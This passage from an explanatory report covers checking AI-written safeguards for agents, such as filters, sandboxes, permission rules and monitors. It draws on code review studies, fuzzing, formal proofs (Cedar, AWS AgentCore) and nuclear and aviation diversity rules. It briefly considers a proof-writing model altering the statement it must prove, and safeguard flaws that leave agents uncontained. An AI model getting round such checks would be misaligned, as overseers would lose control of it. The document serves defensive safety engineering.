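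Giving human reviewers an AI review to start from has had mixed results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews changed where expert developers looked. They found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

An AI review can also make people less careful. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an AI reviewing tool in industry, quotes a developer who feared that colleagues would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. The developers surveyed had found useful ways to deal with the other main difficulties of AI review, but not this one.

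A person who relies on an AI reviewer could miss more flaws than one working alone. Suppose a person working alone catches 50% of flaws, and an AI reviewer catches 40%. If they work independently, both miss 50% × 60% = 30% of flaws. If the person instead approves everything the AI reviewer passes, 60% get through, compared with 50% without the AI reviewer. The real figure probably lies somewhere between 30% and 60%, but surveys of developers' worries can't measure it.

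None of these studies tested whether people catch fewer flaws in AI-written code than in similar human-written code. People's different experience should help them catch some of the flaws a model misses. But the SusVibes tasks suggest that people and models may miss some of the same flaws.

### Making the reviewer more independent

The evidence most strongly supports working out what a safeguard must do before reading its code. For the reading lists, the reviewer would use the specification to write down who might request a list and what should happen in each case. Those cases would probably include Ben requesting Ana's list, and the reviewer could then look for the line that refuses it. A reviewer who starts with the code sees a working login check and may never think of one user requesting another's list.

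Konstantinou and colleagues' tests improved for much the same reason. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of research on people who use automated advice, also supports this order. It notes that people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they must decide before seeing it. Neither result comes from an experiment on code review, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

This method still depends on how the reviewer reads the specification. The model that took "destroy" to mean "delete" would list only deletions, even in a new conversation, so it is better for a person or a different model to write the list.

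Song's results give some direct support for choosing a reviewer from another model family, but the reviewer's ability matters at least as much. The weakest reviewer in that experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came from a different company than the author, Claude, and found only 20% of the planted errors, fewer than Claude itself found. A reviewer from another company may also be biased towards the author, because model judges favour models similar to themselves.

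Small changes should be easier to review, although none of these experiments varied the size of a change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as output rose. Developers could at least submit changes to permission checks separately from new features. But models can miss most of the errors even in short code. The programs in Song's experiment were single functions or classes, and on average neither Claude nor GPT-5.4 found more than 40% of the errors in them.

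Naming an owner for each piece of security code addresses a different problem, that sometimes nobody reviews a change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people had written with AI. Two-thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing, and most closed without any explicit review. Those contributors' changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members.

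Requiring the owner to approve every change would close that gap, but the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggest that people can approve changes with little review. The owner could instead record which cases they checked. He and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

A developer can also estimate the conditional detection rate directly, by collecting flaws that the company's coding agent has introduced and giving them to each candidate reviewer. The test should also include sound code, so that a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything. Fifty flaws would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer that catches 20% from one that catches 50%. But somebody would already have found every flaw in the test, so it would tend to overrate any reviewer that resembles whoever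 found them.

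## Do tests and proofs fail differently from a second model?

A reviewing model judges a safeguard by reading its code, so a mistake that looked right to the author may also look right to the reviewer. Other checks don't depend on how the code looks. Static analysis works out properties of a program without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs and records any crashes. Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and compares their results. A machine-checked proof shows that a program satisfies a precise statement for every input the statement covers, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

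The table applies these checks to two possible faults in the invented filter. One is a crash on extremely long commands, and the other is the original oversight of blocking deletions but not overwriting.

| Check | Crash on a very long command | Overwriting allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Often finds it | Misses it unless one of its rules covers overwriting |
| Fuzzing | Finds it if an input is long enough | Misses it, because the filter runs normally |
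| Differential testing | Finds it if the other filter doesn't crash | Finds it if the other filter blocks overwriting |
| Machine-checked proof | Finds it if the statement rules out crashes | Finds it if the statement forbids overwriting |

A fuzzer can detect a crash without anyone specifying that crashes are failures, but none of these checks can detect overwriting unless someone has thought of it first.

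Static analysis can miss a danger that its rules don't describe. For example, it can often trace a user's text into a database command, but it won't detect a missing ownership check if no rule specifies that reading lists have owners. If the AI that wrote the code also writes the rules, it can repeat its mistake in them. It can also mark a genuine warning as a false alarm for the same reason.

Fuzzing depends on faults causing a detectable failure when the program runs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs and had most success with the simplest. Using a model helps, but the check then depends on a model's judgement again. An AI author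 that writes the program generating the inputs can also limit what fuzzing tests. If the author thinks only of deletions, the fuzzer may try ten million deletions without testing any other operation.

Differential testing uses a second program as the oracle, so it can expose a logic bug that nobody has described. The security company Trail of Bits had Codex compare cryptographic libraries that implement the same standards. According to its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), this uncovered several issues, including some in how the libraries handle the certificates that identify websites. But differential testing misses any fault that both programs share, such as the circle mistake in the anti-missile programs. A shared fault is especially likely if a model has seen the first program before writing the second, as in the satellite catalogue experiment.

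A proof covers every input, but its guarantee depends on the proved statement being the right one, the mathematical description of the computer being accurate, and the proof checker working. An AI author can leave a case out of the statement as easily as out of a test.

### How Amazon checked Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, used all four methods to build Cedar, an open-source language for permission rules. An application asks Cedar's engine about each request, and the engine applies the rules to allow or deny it. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, give the example of an application for task lists, where one rule lets users do anything with a list they own:

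```
permit(principal, action, resource)
when { resource has owner && resource.owner == principal };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what the request would affect. The condition is the ownership check that the reading-list function lacked.

Suppose one rule permits owners to delete their lists, and a developer adds another that forbids AI agents from deleting any list. If an agent asks to delete a list that it owns, both rules apply, and Cedar denies the request. Cedar's developers proved that it denies any request to which a forbidding rule applies, whatever the other rules are. This is one of seven properties they proved. Another is that Cedar denies every request that no rule permits.

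Because of this default, a forgotten permission only blocks legitimate work, which users will report. But if someone forgets to forbid an action, or leaves a condition out of a permission, Cedar still allows too much.

The proofs are about a model of Cedar (here a simplified program, not an AI model) written in Lean, a language for both programming and proof. The model has 1,673 lines, about a tenth as many as the production code's 15,693 lines of Rust, and the proofs add another 5,714. The model leaves out optimizations, detailed error messages and the parser, which reads the text of a rule. The code for its central decision is only a few lines long. It allows a request if at least one permitting rule applies and no forbidding rule does, and otherwise denies it.

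Customers run the Rust code, which the proofs don't cover. The developers therefore compare it with the program that the proofs do cover, by running both on randomly generated rules, data and requests. Each test runs for six hours a day, usually on millions of inputs. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong or the intended behaviour is unclear. The developers also test properties of the Rust code directly, for example that printing a rule and reading it back produces the same rule.

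Cedar's validator adds static analysis by comparing rules with a schema, a list of the kinds of users, resources and actions that exist. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when it runs, so if a forbidding rule contains a misspelled name, Cedar could skip it and allow a request that the rule should have blocked. The developers proved that a rule the validator accepts never causes that sort of error.

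| Technique | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | The validator could run forever on certain inputs |
| Random comparison of the model with the Rust code | 10 | The two programs measured the length of a text differently |
| Random tests of properties of the Rust code | 11 | The formatter, which tidies the layout of rules, dropped comments |

The disagreement about text length arose because characters can reasonably be counted in several ways, much like the two ways of measuring an angle in the 1986 specification. The developers removed the feature. In another case, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. Comparing the program with the Lean model can therefore reveal errors in either one.

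Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three appeared only with inputs that the generators hadn't produced. Three involved malformed rules or schemas, which the generators didn't systematically create, and three were in functions that no test called. Work on the proofs caught one of the nine, which could make the validator run forever. A proof about the Lean model couldn't have caught another, because the mistake was in the Rust code for the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group.

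A good generator is hard to write. Independent random choices would mostly produce rules that refer to users and data that don't exist, so the developers usually generate a schema first and fit everything else to it. Even then, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

These results are good evidence that proofs and random tests catch different bugs. They don't show how many misunderstandings got into both the model and the Rust code, because the two would agree in those cases. Cedar also predates the agents in the experiments on AI-written programs, so its record doesn't show how well the same process would work if one AI model wrote both versions.

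### When a model drafts the rules

AWS lets customers use a language model to write Cedar rules for AI agents. Its service Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks them against the rules. AWS previewed the service at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2025. The preview already let customers write rules in natural language, according to Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which also shows a rule that lets users with the role of refund agent issue refunds below 200. AWS fully released the service on 3 March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

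AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two checks on each draft rule. The service first builds a schema from the agent's tool descriptions and checks that the rule refers only to tools and inputs that exist. A program called Cedar Analysis then turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for signs of a mistake, such as a rule that allows everything or one that can never apply. In one AWS example, a rule requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier, probably because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". Another allows a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order.

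When an administrator puts a set of rules into use, the service also checks for conflicts between them. Cedar Analysis can show the effect of an edit too. Suppose a rule allows discounts except on limited editions, and someone narrows the exception to limited editions in quantities above 200. The analysis reports that the new version allows more, even though the extra condition might look like it tightens the rule.

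These checks have an advantage over a second model's opinion because they use logic to cover every possible request. But they look for rules that make no sense, so they can miss a coherent rule that isn't what the administrator wanted. Suppose an administrator asks for a rule that lets customers see their own orders, and the model writes one that lets any customer with an active account see any order. The rule refers to real tools, allows some requests and not others, and conflicts with nothing, so it would probably pass. If the model had also left out the active-account condition, the rule would let everyone see every order and the analysis would flag it, so the irrelevant condition hides the missing restriction to a customer's own orders.

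AWS says this process significantly improves the accuracy of drafts but gives no figures. *AutoCedar* (2026) measured a similar approach, in which Cedar's validator and a solver return each failure, with any counterexample, to the model. The resulting rules were equivalent to the reference answer in 89% of 200 cases that had one, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the rules directly.

A separate benchmark in the same paper gave the system a formal statement of what each rule had to achieve, and the system's rules met it in all 221 tasks. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably come from misunderstanding what people want rather than from writing the rules. The schema can also be at fault. In a test based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management, *AutoCedar* correctly decided 99.3% of the requests its schema could express, but the schema couldn't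 express about one request in seven.

AWS has since added another language, Dogwood, for rules about the order of an agent's actions. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that a model can draft these rules too, and that the rules can call a service that detects inappropriate content in free text. Logic alone can't establish what a rule that calls this service will block, because the decision depends partly on how the service classifies the text.

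### Proofs for 123 libraries

Cedar's developers didn't prove anything about their Rust code because they considered the available tools too limited. In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem reported proofs about compiled programs, the form in which software runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks.

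All the libraries already had fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the places where those tests feed data into a library. For each one, Claude proved that the program would finish normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a violation of a condition set by the test's author). The core of Rocq, an established proof checker, then confirmed the proofs.

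According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted the fuzz tests into formal statements automatically, so whoever wrote each test determined what Claude had to prove. This removes one way for Claude to repeat its own oversight.

OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. This is stronger evidence than Cedar's four bugs that proof and fuzzing miss different things, because the proofs and the fuzzing used the same entry points and much the same definition of failure. Fuzzing tries a sample of the inputs, whereas a proof has to account for all of them, including those a fuzzer would almost never generate. Suppose a bug affects one input in a billion and a fuzzer tries five million random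 inputs a day. The fuzzer would take 200 days on average to find the bug, but a proof could not be completed while the bug remained.

A proof based on a fuzz test doesn't cover anything the test leaves out. It would not have caught the three Cedar bugs in functions that no test called. The guarantee is also limited to programs that do one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Anthropic couldn't prove every target it tried, and it has invited others to check its work.

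The main limitation for safeguards is that most of these statements are about crashes. A permission check that lets everyone in may never crash, so it could pass this kind of proof.

Claude also proved something stronger, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. OAuth has published standards too, so a similar proof could in principle have exposed the missing address check in Cloudflare's library, but only if whoever translated the standard into formal language had included that check.

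### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The main objection to proof is that it moves the risk into the specification. If a model interprets "destroy" as "delete", it can write a specification that requires the filter to block every deletion outside the workspace, then prove that the filter meets it. The proof would be valid, but an agent could still destroy files there by overwriting them.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about AI-written proofs but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the properties they proved. Keles argues that the proof itself needs no human review, but that the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker do, and a mistake in any of them can undermine the result. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case closer to agent safeguards. Boris Cherny,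 the head of Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in formal language, which led to 16 fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good result but say such an exercise doesn't establish that the code is correct.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) shows how a program can satisfy a specification that is wrong. A model wrote a specification for a function that switches letters between upper and lower case. It required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also have passed. It also excluded characters such as "+", although the function handles them. A similar gap in the reading-list example would be a specification that applies only if the person asking owns the list. A proof that the program meets it would be correct about Ana but wouldn't cover Ben.

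*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes. It used 1,403 programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. Each of three models had to write a formal specification from the written requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification is faithful to the requirement, a faulty program should fail this check.

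Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. But the most dangerous results are the faulty programs that passed. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that half of all programs are faulty.

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Share of passing programs that would be faulty |
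|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

A pass with GPT-5.5's specification lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 13%, which is useful evidence but far from the certainty people expect of a proof. A failure is much weaker evidence, because most correct programs failed too. Across the three models, faulty programs passed 185 times. In 111 of those cases the specification had followed the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault.

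Wang and colleagues also had a model reason about each program in ordinary language and then judge whether it met its requirements. These judgments were better than the formal specifications at predicting whether programs met their requirements. So if a model writes the specification, a formal check isn't necessarily more reliable than a model's judgment.

Showing the model the code causes part of the problem. On correct programs, specifications based on the code alone passed 23% of the time, compared with 18% when the model also had the requirement. A specification that describes what the code already does is easier to prove, but it can't show whether the code does the right thing. Tests that a model writes after seeing the code have the same weakness.

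The one-quarter figure may be too low for current models. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they couldn't classify 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, some of which may have been faithful. In a separate test, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of problems, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup, though only 81.3% passed the benchmark's stricter scoring. Those tasks apparently didn't include a faulty program for Claude to copy.

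A specification that contradicts itself is especially dangerous because anything can be proved from a contradiction, so even a faulty program can pass. This worry seems smaller in practice, as *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that models rarely wrote such specifications. The paper recommends giving models formal specifications to start from where possible, because this reduces errors.

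### Who writes the statement, and who can change it?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, addresses a different worry, that a model might invent steps in a proof. The proof checker rejects any invalid step, and the agent has to try again. This is the biggest difference from review by a second model, which might find an invalid argument convincing. The checker is also small, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than the millions of lines in a large proof. But it checks only the steps of the proof, so the statement being proved has to be protected separately.

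One precaution is to stop the model that writes the proof from changing the statement it has to prove. In *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026), a developer describes keeping the statements in a separate folder and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to confirm that each proof establishes exactly what its statement requires. The developer also runs a registry where human experts can sign off on the statements.

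In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic compared the theorem Claude had proved with the version already in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, and ran the proof through a second, independently written checker. An invalid step would then get through only if both checkers accepted it. Most safeguards have no such trusted statement, so somebody has to write one.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, November 2026) shows how much of the work people can hand over if they keep control of the specification. It describes proofs of important security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. People guided an agent as it wrote the specifications, and other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Lean's checker had to confirm every proof against the approved specification. The result depends on about 26,000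 lines that people have to trust, roughly one for every 250 lines of proof.

That is a large saving, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to review. A rule such as "no member may see another member's list" is much easier for a person to write and verify. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a related product that checks AI-generated answers against formal rules. The system proposes corrections to those rules, and a person must approve each one.

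Cedar's analysis can also compare two sets of rules, searching every possible request for one that the first set allows and the second refuses. A person could write the rules for the reading lists without seeing the model's version, then let the program find the differences. It would find Ben's request if only the person or only the model had forgotten the ownership check, but not if both had.

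## What do safety rules and AI developers' own policies require?

Comparing rules written by a person with rules written by a model can expose a forgotten ownership check, but only if somebody writes a second set. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long had to decide when to require a second, different system. They don't always require one, and they are wary of claims about how much the difference helps.

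### When a reactor needs a different kind of backup

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor when measurements such as pressure go out of range. It has several redundant channels, so one broken part doesn't disable it. But if every channel runs the same program, one mistake in that program can disable them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure, also known as a common-mode failure. In 1969, the NRC's predecessor asked reactor manufacturers to look for such failures.

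NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how the commission's staff review digital systems. NRC doesn't believe that traditional design analysis can predict how likely these failures are. The applicant, usually the plant's owner, therefore has to suppose that one has happened and work out how the plant would respond. The current policy, which the commissioners approved in May 2023, has four points:

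1. The applicant must assess the plant's defences against common-cause failure, in a depth that matches the digital system's importance to risk.
2. The applicant must analyse each supposed failure using realistic assumptions about the plant, an approach based on risk, or both.
3. The applicant must show that the plant can reasonably prevent or limit the failure, or that it adds little to the risk. If a failure matters and other measures aren't adequate, "then a diverse means must be provided."
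4. The control room must have displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these must be unlikely to fail from the same cause. An applicant may propose another arrangement if the plant is equally safe.

A diverse means is a backup that is unlikely to be disabled by the same mistake as the system it backs up. It can do the same job as that system or a different job that also protects the plant. It doesn't have to meet the full standards for safety equipment if its quality is good enough, and an operator can work it by hand if there is time.

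The NRC doesn't require every digital system to have a backup of a different design. An applicant can justify not having one with any of several arguments, but some are hard to make.

| Argument | What NRC staff look for |
|---|---|
| The system already contains enough diversity | Each part can do the job alone, and the parts share no resources or engineering tools whose failure could disable them all |
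| Testing has found every design mistake | Tests of every combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic |
| A failure is unlikely enough | Good design, a good development process and operating experience, for less important systems only |
| The consequences are acceptable | The plant stays within its safety limits even if the failure happens |

The testing standard is much stricter than running many random cases. Suppose a permission check for an AI agent has 40 yes-or-no inputs. A computer running a million tests a second would take 13 days to test all 1.1 trillion or so combinations. If each decision also depends on the previous request, testing every pair of requests would take the same computer 38 billion years. A check with ten inputs and no memory has only 1,024 cases, few enough for a person to read through the expected answer to each one. This is a good argument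 for keeping permission checks small.

The condition about engineering tools is the most relevant to AI-written safeguards. NRC wrote it for nuclear plants, and it doesn't bind AI developers. But a coding agent that writes both a filter and a sandbox's rules is also a shared engineering tool, and a mistake it tends to repeat could weaken both layers. By NRC's standard, a developer couldn't treat those layers as diverse just because they are different kinds of safeguard.

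NRC staff normally give the control room's air-conditioning less scrutiny than the system that shuts down the reactor. But if a minor system is connected to a more important one, they expect the applicant to assess both by the methods suited to the important one. Claude Cowork's list of connected folders would therefore deserve the same scrutiny as its permission system and virtual machine if, as seems likely, both depend on the list.

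NRC also says that a manual control should connect downstream of any equipment the failure could affect, so that the operator's command doesn't have to pass through the broken system. An approval prompt in a coding agent may not meet this condition. If the harness controls when the prompt appears, a bug in the harness can also keep it from appearing. A stop button that cuts off the agent's virtual machine from outside would still work.

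A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that only partly starts while the control room display shows a successful start. Operators may take longer to notice and correct this than if nothing had started. A sandbox that appears to be on but covers only some of an agent's tools could mislead its user in the same way.

The policy has become more flexible. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to accept risk-based arguments, even for plants that would have no automatic backup of a different kind. They agreed, with some edits. The staff's detailed review criteria aren't legally binding, but an applicant who departs from them has to explain why the alternative still satisfies the regulations.

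### Six kinds of diversity

NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), largely prepared by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, addresses how different a backup has to be when an applicant needs a diverse one. It builds on six kinds of diversity from earlier NRC guidance.

| Kind of diversity | Example of a large difference |
|---|---|
| Design | Analogue circuits in one system, a digital computer in the other |
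| Equipment | Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs |
| Function | Inserting control rods, or adding boron to absorb neutrons |
| Human | Different companies design the two systems |
| Signal | One system measures pressure, the other measures neutrons |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure |

The guidance ranks the options within each kind by expected effectiveness. For software, it ranks different algorithms first and different programming languages last. The low rank of languages fits Nogueira and colleagues' finding that changing the language helped AI-written programs less than changing the model.

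Oak Ridge's researchers then looked at what other industries and nuclear plants abroad had done, and grouped the acceptable combinations into three strategies. The first pairs fundamentally different technologies, as at Sizewell in Britain, where an analogue system backs up a computer. The second pairs two kinds of digital technology, as at Olkiluoto in Finland, where one system uses ordinary processors and another uses programmable logic chips. The third, and least diverse, pairs two makes of processor. All three also call for different design companies, functions and signals.

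The demand for different signals and functions matters because one mistaken requirement can cause two otherwise different systems to fail. According to the NRC, these two kinds of diversity protect particularly well against flawed requirements. The filter that blocked only deletions had such a flaw. A second filter written by another company's model would check the same command and might also treat "destroy" as meaning only "delete". A monitor that compares the files outside the workspace before and after each action uses a different signal, so it would detect an overwritten file even if its author had thought only of deletions.

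Combining six kinds of diversity into one judgement is difficult. Oak Ridge's researchers proposed a numerical score, but the NRC now warns its staff that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it shouldn't be the only justification for a design. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that countries use different criteria for diverse backups and that there is no consensus on how much diversity is enough.

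### Flight-control computers at Airbus and Boeing

The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, was an early airliner whose flight controls depended on computers. NRC describes it as having five such computers of two types.

| Computer | Number | Processor | Control program | Monitor program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator and aileron computer | 2 | Motorola 68010 | Pascal | C |
| Spoiler and elevator computer | 3 | Intel 80186 | Assembly language | Pascal |

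Each computer has two channels. The control channel calculates how to move the wing and tail surfaces, and the monitor channel makes its own calculation and compares the results. If the monitor detects a failure, another computer takes over. Different companies supplied the two types of computer, and separate teams programmed the control and monitor channels.

The two types also follow different control laws, the rules that turn the pilot's commands into movements. The spoiler and elevator computers can take over with simpler laws if the others fail. A mistake in the more elaborate laws therefore need not affect the backup, as it would if both types had to meet the same requirements.

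Airbus kept this approach in later aircraft but changed the details. On the A340, one company supplied both types of computer, but separate teams developed them. A tool generated the primary computers' control program, while people wrote the secondary computers' program. The A380 has three computers of each type and no mechanical backup for the electronic controls.

A dissimilar backup helps only with the functions it can perform. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight-control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei in June 2020. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, so the crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without another known failure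 of this type.

Boeing chose differently for the 777, certified in 1995. Its three primary flight computers are identical, but each contains three processors of different makes that perform the same calculation. Boeing had initially proposed having separate teams write the software, but NRC gives three reasons why it changed its mind:

- Managing several teams would be burdensome and prone to error.
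- Keeping the teams apart would restrict communication with the system's engineers, so mistakes in the requirements might go uncorrected.
- Separate versions wouldn't be effective at avoiding common programming errors.

One team therefore wrote a single program in the language Ada, and Boeing used a different compiler for each type of processor. Using different compilers and processors can protect against a fault in one of them, but a mistake in the Ada program would affect all nine processors. Boeing also used formal methods to check the flight-control algorithms. Both companies' aircraft won certification, so regulators haven't treated separately written software as the only acceptable approach.

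### How aviation regulators treat claims of independence

The basic rule for large aircraft is that no single failure may have a catastrophic result. Regulators expect manufacturers to consider design mistakes that could make several components fail, as well as broken parts. Brazilian, European, American and Canadian regulators have disagreed about how far manufacturers must go, and experts from the four authorities met from 2022 to 2025 to agree on an interpretation.

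The Certification Management Team's report, *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, describes a recurring dispute over whether a sufficiently rigorous development process makes mistakes unlikely enough, or whether the aircraft should still be able to tolerate a mistake that gets through, for example by having dissimilar components or a monitor. The authorities found it hard to apply a consistent standard because the usual methods for analysing shared errors are qualitative.

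The agreed method starts by identifying where a shared mistake could be catastrophic. The manufacturer then examines which design features would tolerate the mistake, whether further protection is feasible, and whether the remaining exposure is acceptable. The Certification Management Team discusses several possible reasons to accept that exposure, including a record of successful service, simplicity, extra testing and crew intervention. The A330 landing shows that a service record can be weak evidence about a rare shared fault, and that a prepared crew can matter a great deal.

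Manufacturers can't rely on dissimilar software to make up for poor development. Ashmore and colleagues explain that under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, the protection dissimilar software gives can't usually be measured. Manufacturers therefore usually treat it as an addition to the standard's other activities. The US Federal Aviation Administration's software guidance, *AC 20-115D*, is based on DO-178C and closely matches its European equivalent.

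But another aviation standard does allow less demanding development when components are independent. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) describes how the standard assigns assurance levels, from A, the most demanding, to E. If a mistake in one component could be catastrophic, that component needs level A. If two independent components would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer may be able to develop both at level B, or one at A and the other as low as C. If the claim of independence is unjustified, the two components could fail together, and at least one of them would also have been developed less rigorously.

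Aviation's rules for software tools come closest to a rule about AI authors and reviewers. These tools can insert errors when they write code or miss errors when they check it. According to Pothon, a code generator needs no formal qualification if the developer fully verifies its output. If another tool does some of this verification, that tool needs qualification, and the developer must prevent the two tools from sharing a mistake. Acceptable methods include having separate people develop the checking tool or using a different technical approach.

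Pothon applies this strictly. Two tools that share a code library can't count as dissimilar, and even tools written in the same programming language may not. By that standard, a coding agent and a reviewing agent that run the same model would fail, even if the reviewer started a new conversation. Using models from different companies would be easier to defend, although their training data may overlap. But Pothon's paper is one consultant's view, and an industry forum that discussed dissimilar tools didn't reach a consensus.

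### What diversity costs

Ashmore and colleagues note that separate versions cost more because someone has to develop the extra software, but they give no figures. They describe a 1985 experiment that shows some of the benefits and costs, in which professional programmers built a naval command system of about 8,000 lines with alternative versions of its important parts. The system tested each part's output and, if the result was unacceptable, went back and ran the alternative.

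This arrangement adequately handled 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%, but it made the program larger and slower and increased its memory use. It also adds another way to fail, because the test that decides whether an output is acceptable can be wrong.

Diversity can also lead an engineer to choose a worse component. The American chemical industry's safety guidance, which NRC quotes, warns that diversity "can cause serious problems when reliability is sacrificed to achieve diversity". It recommends using a different component only when a reliable one is available. Similarly, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing a strong model's programs with weaker ones sometimes made the group less reliable.

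AI has weakened the objection about development costs more than the other objections, because a coding agent can produce another version quickly. Someone still has to decide what happens when two permission checks disagree. They also have to update both checks whenever the rules change, because updating only one would create new disagreements.

Boeing's concern about communication is still valid. If two coding agents work separately and one notices that "destroy" is ambiguous, isolation could keep the other from learning about it. The developer could have both agents send such questions to the person responsible for the specification, who would correct it for everyone while the designs stay separate. Both versions would then depend on the corrected wording, so it would need careful review.

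Ashmore and colleagues suggest running an older version of the software alongside the new one as a cheaper source of diversity. This can help if the new version only improves performance, but it's a poor choice if the new version fixes a safety problem, because the old one still has that problem.

### What OpenAI's policies cover

Nuclear and aviation regulators examine how a particular safety system could fail. OpenAI's policies also address the broader question of whether a model has strong enough safeguards for people to use or develop it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

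At OpenAI, an internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Different people recommend and approve the safeguards, but they are all part of OpenAI's own governance. Approving the type and level of a safeguard is also different from checking its code. The group could be right to recommend a sandbox, but a coding agent could still give it the wrong rules.

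In May 2026, OpenAI published a further framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to models the company has released. In some cases it also covers models used internally, with respect to "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". A flaw in an internal sandbox could create such a risk, whether a person or a model wrote the sandbox's rules.

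eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that OpenAI's requirements for safe development now vary with the level of risk. The NRC similarly asks for more detailed analysis of systems that matter more to safety.

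OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. It also requires a review before a model is used more widely. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment around its systems. A safety case would be well suited to examining shared failure. Following the NRC's approach, OpenAI could assume that every safeguard written by one model has the same flaw, then show what would still stop an agent.

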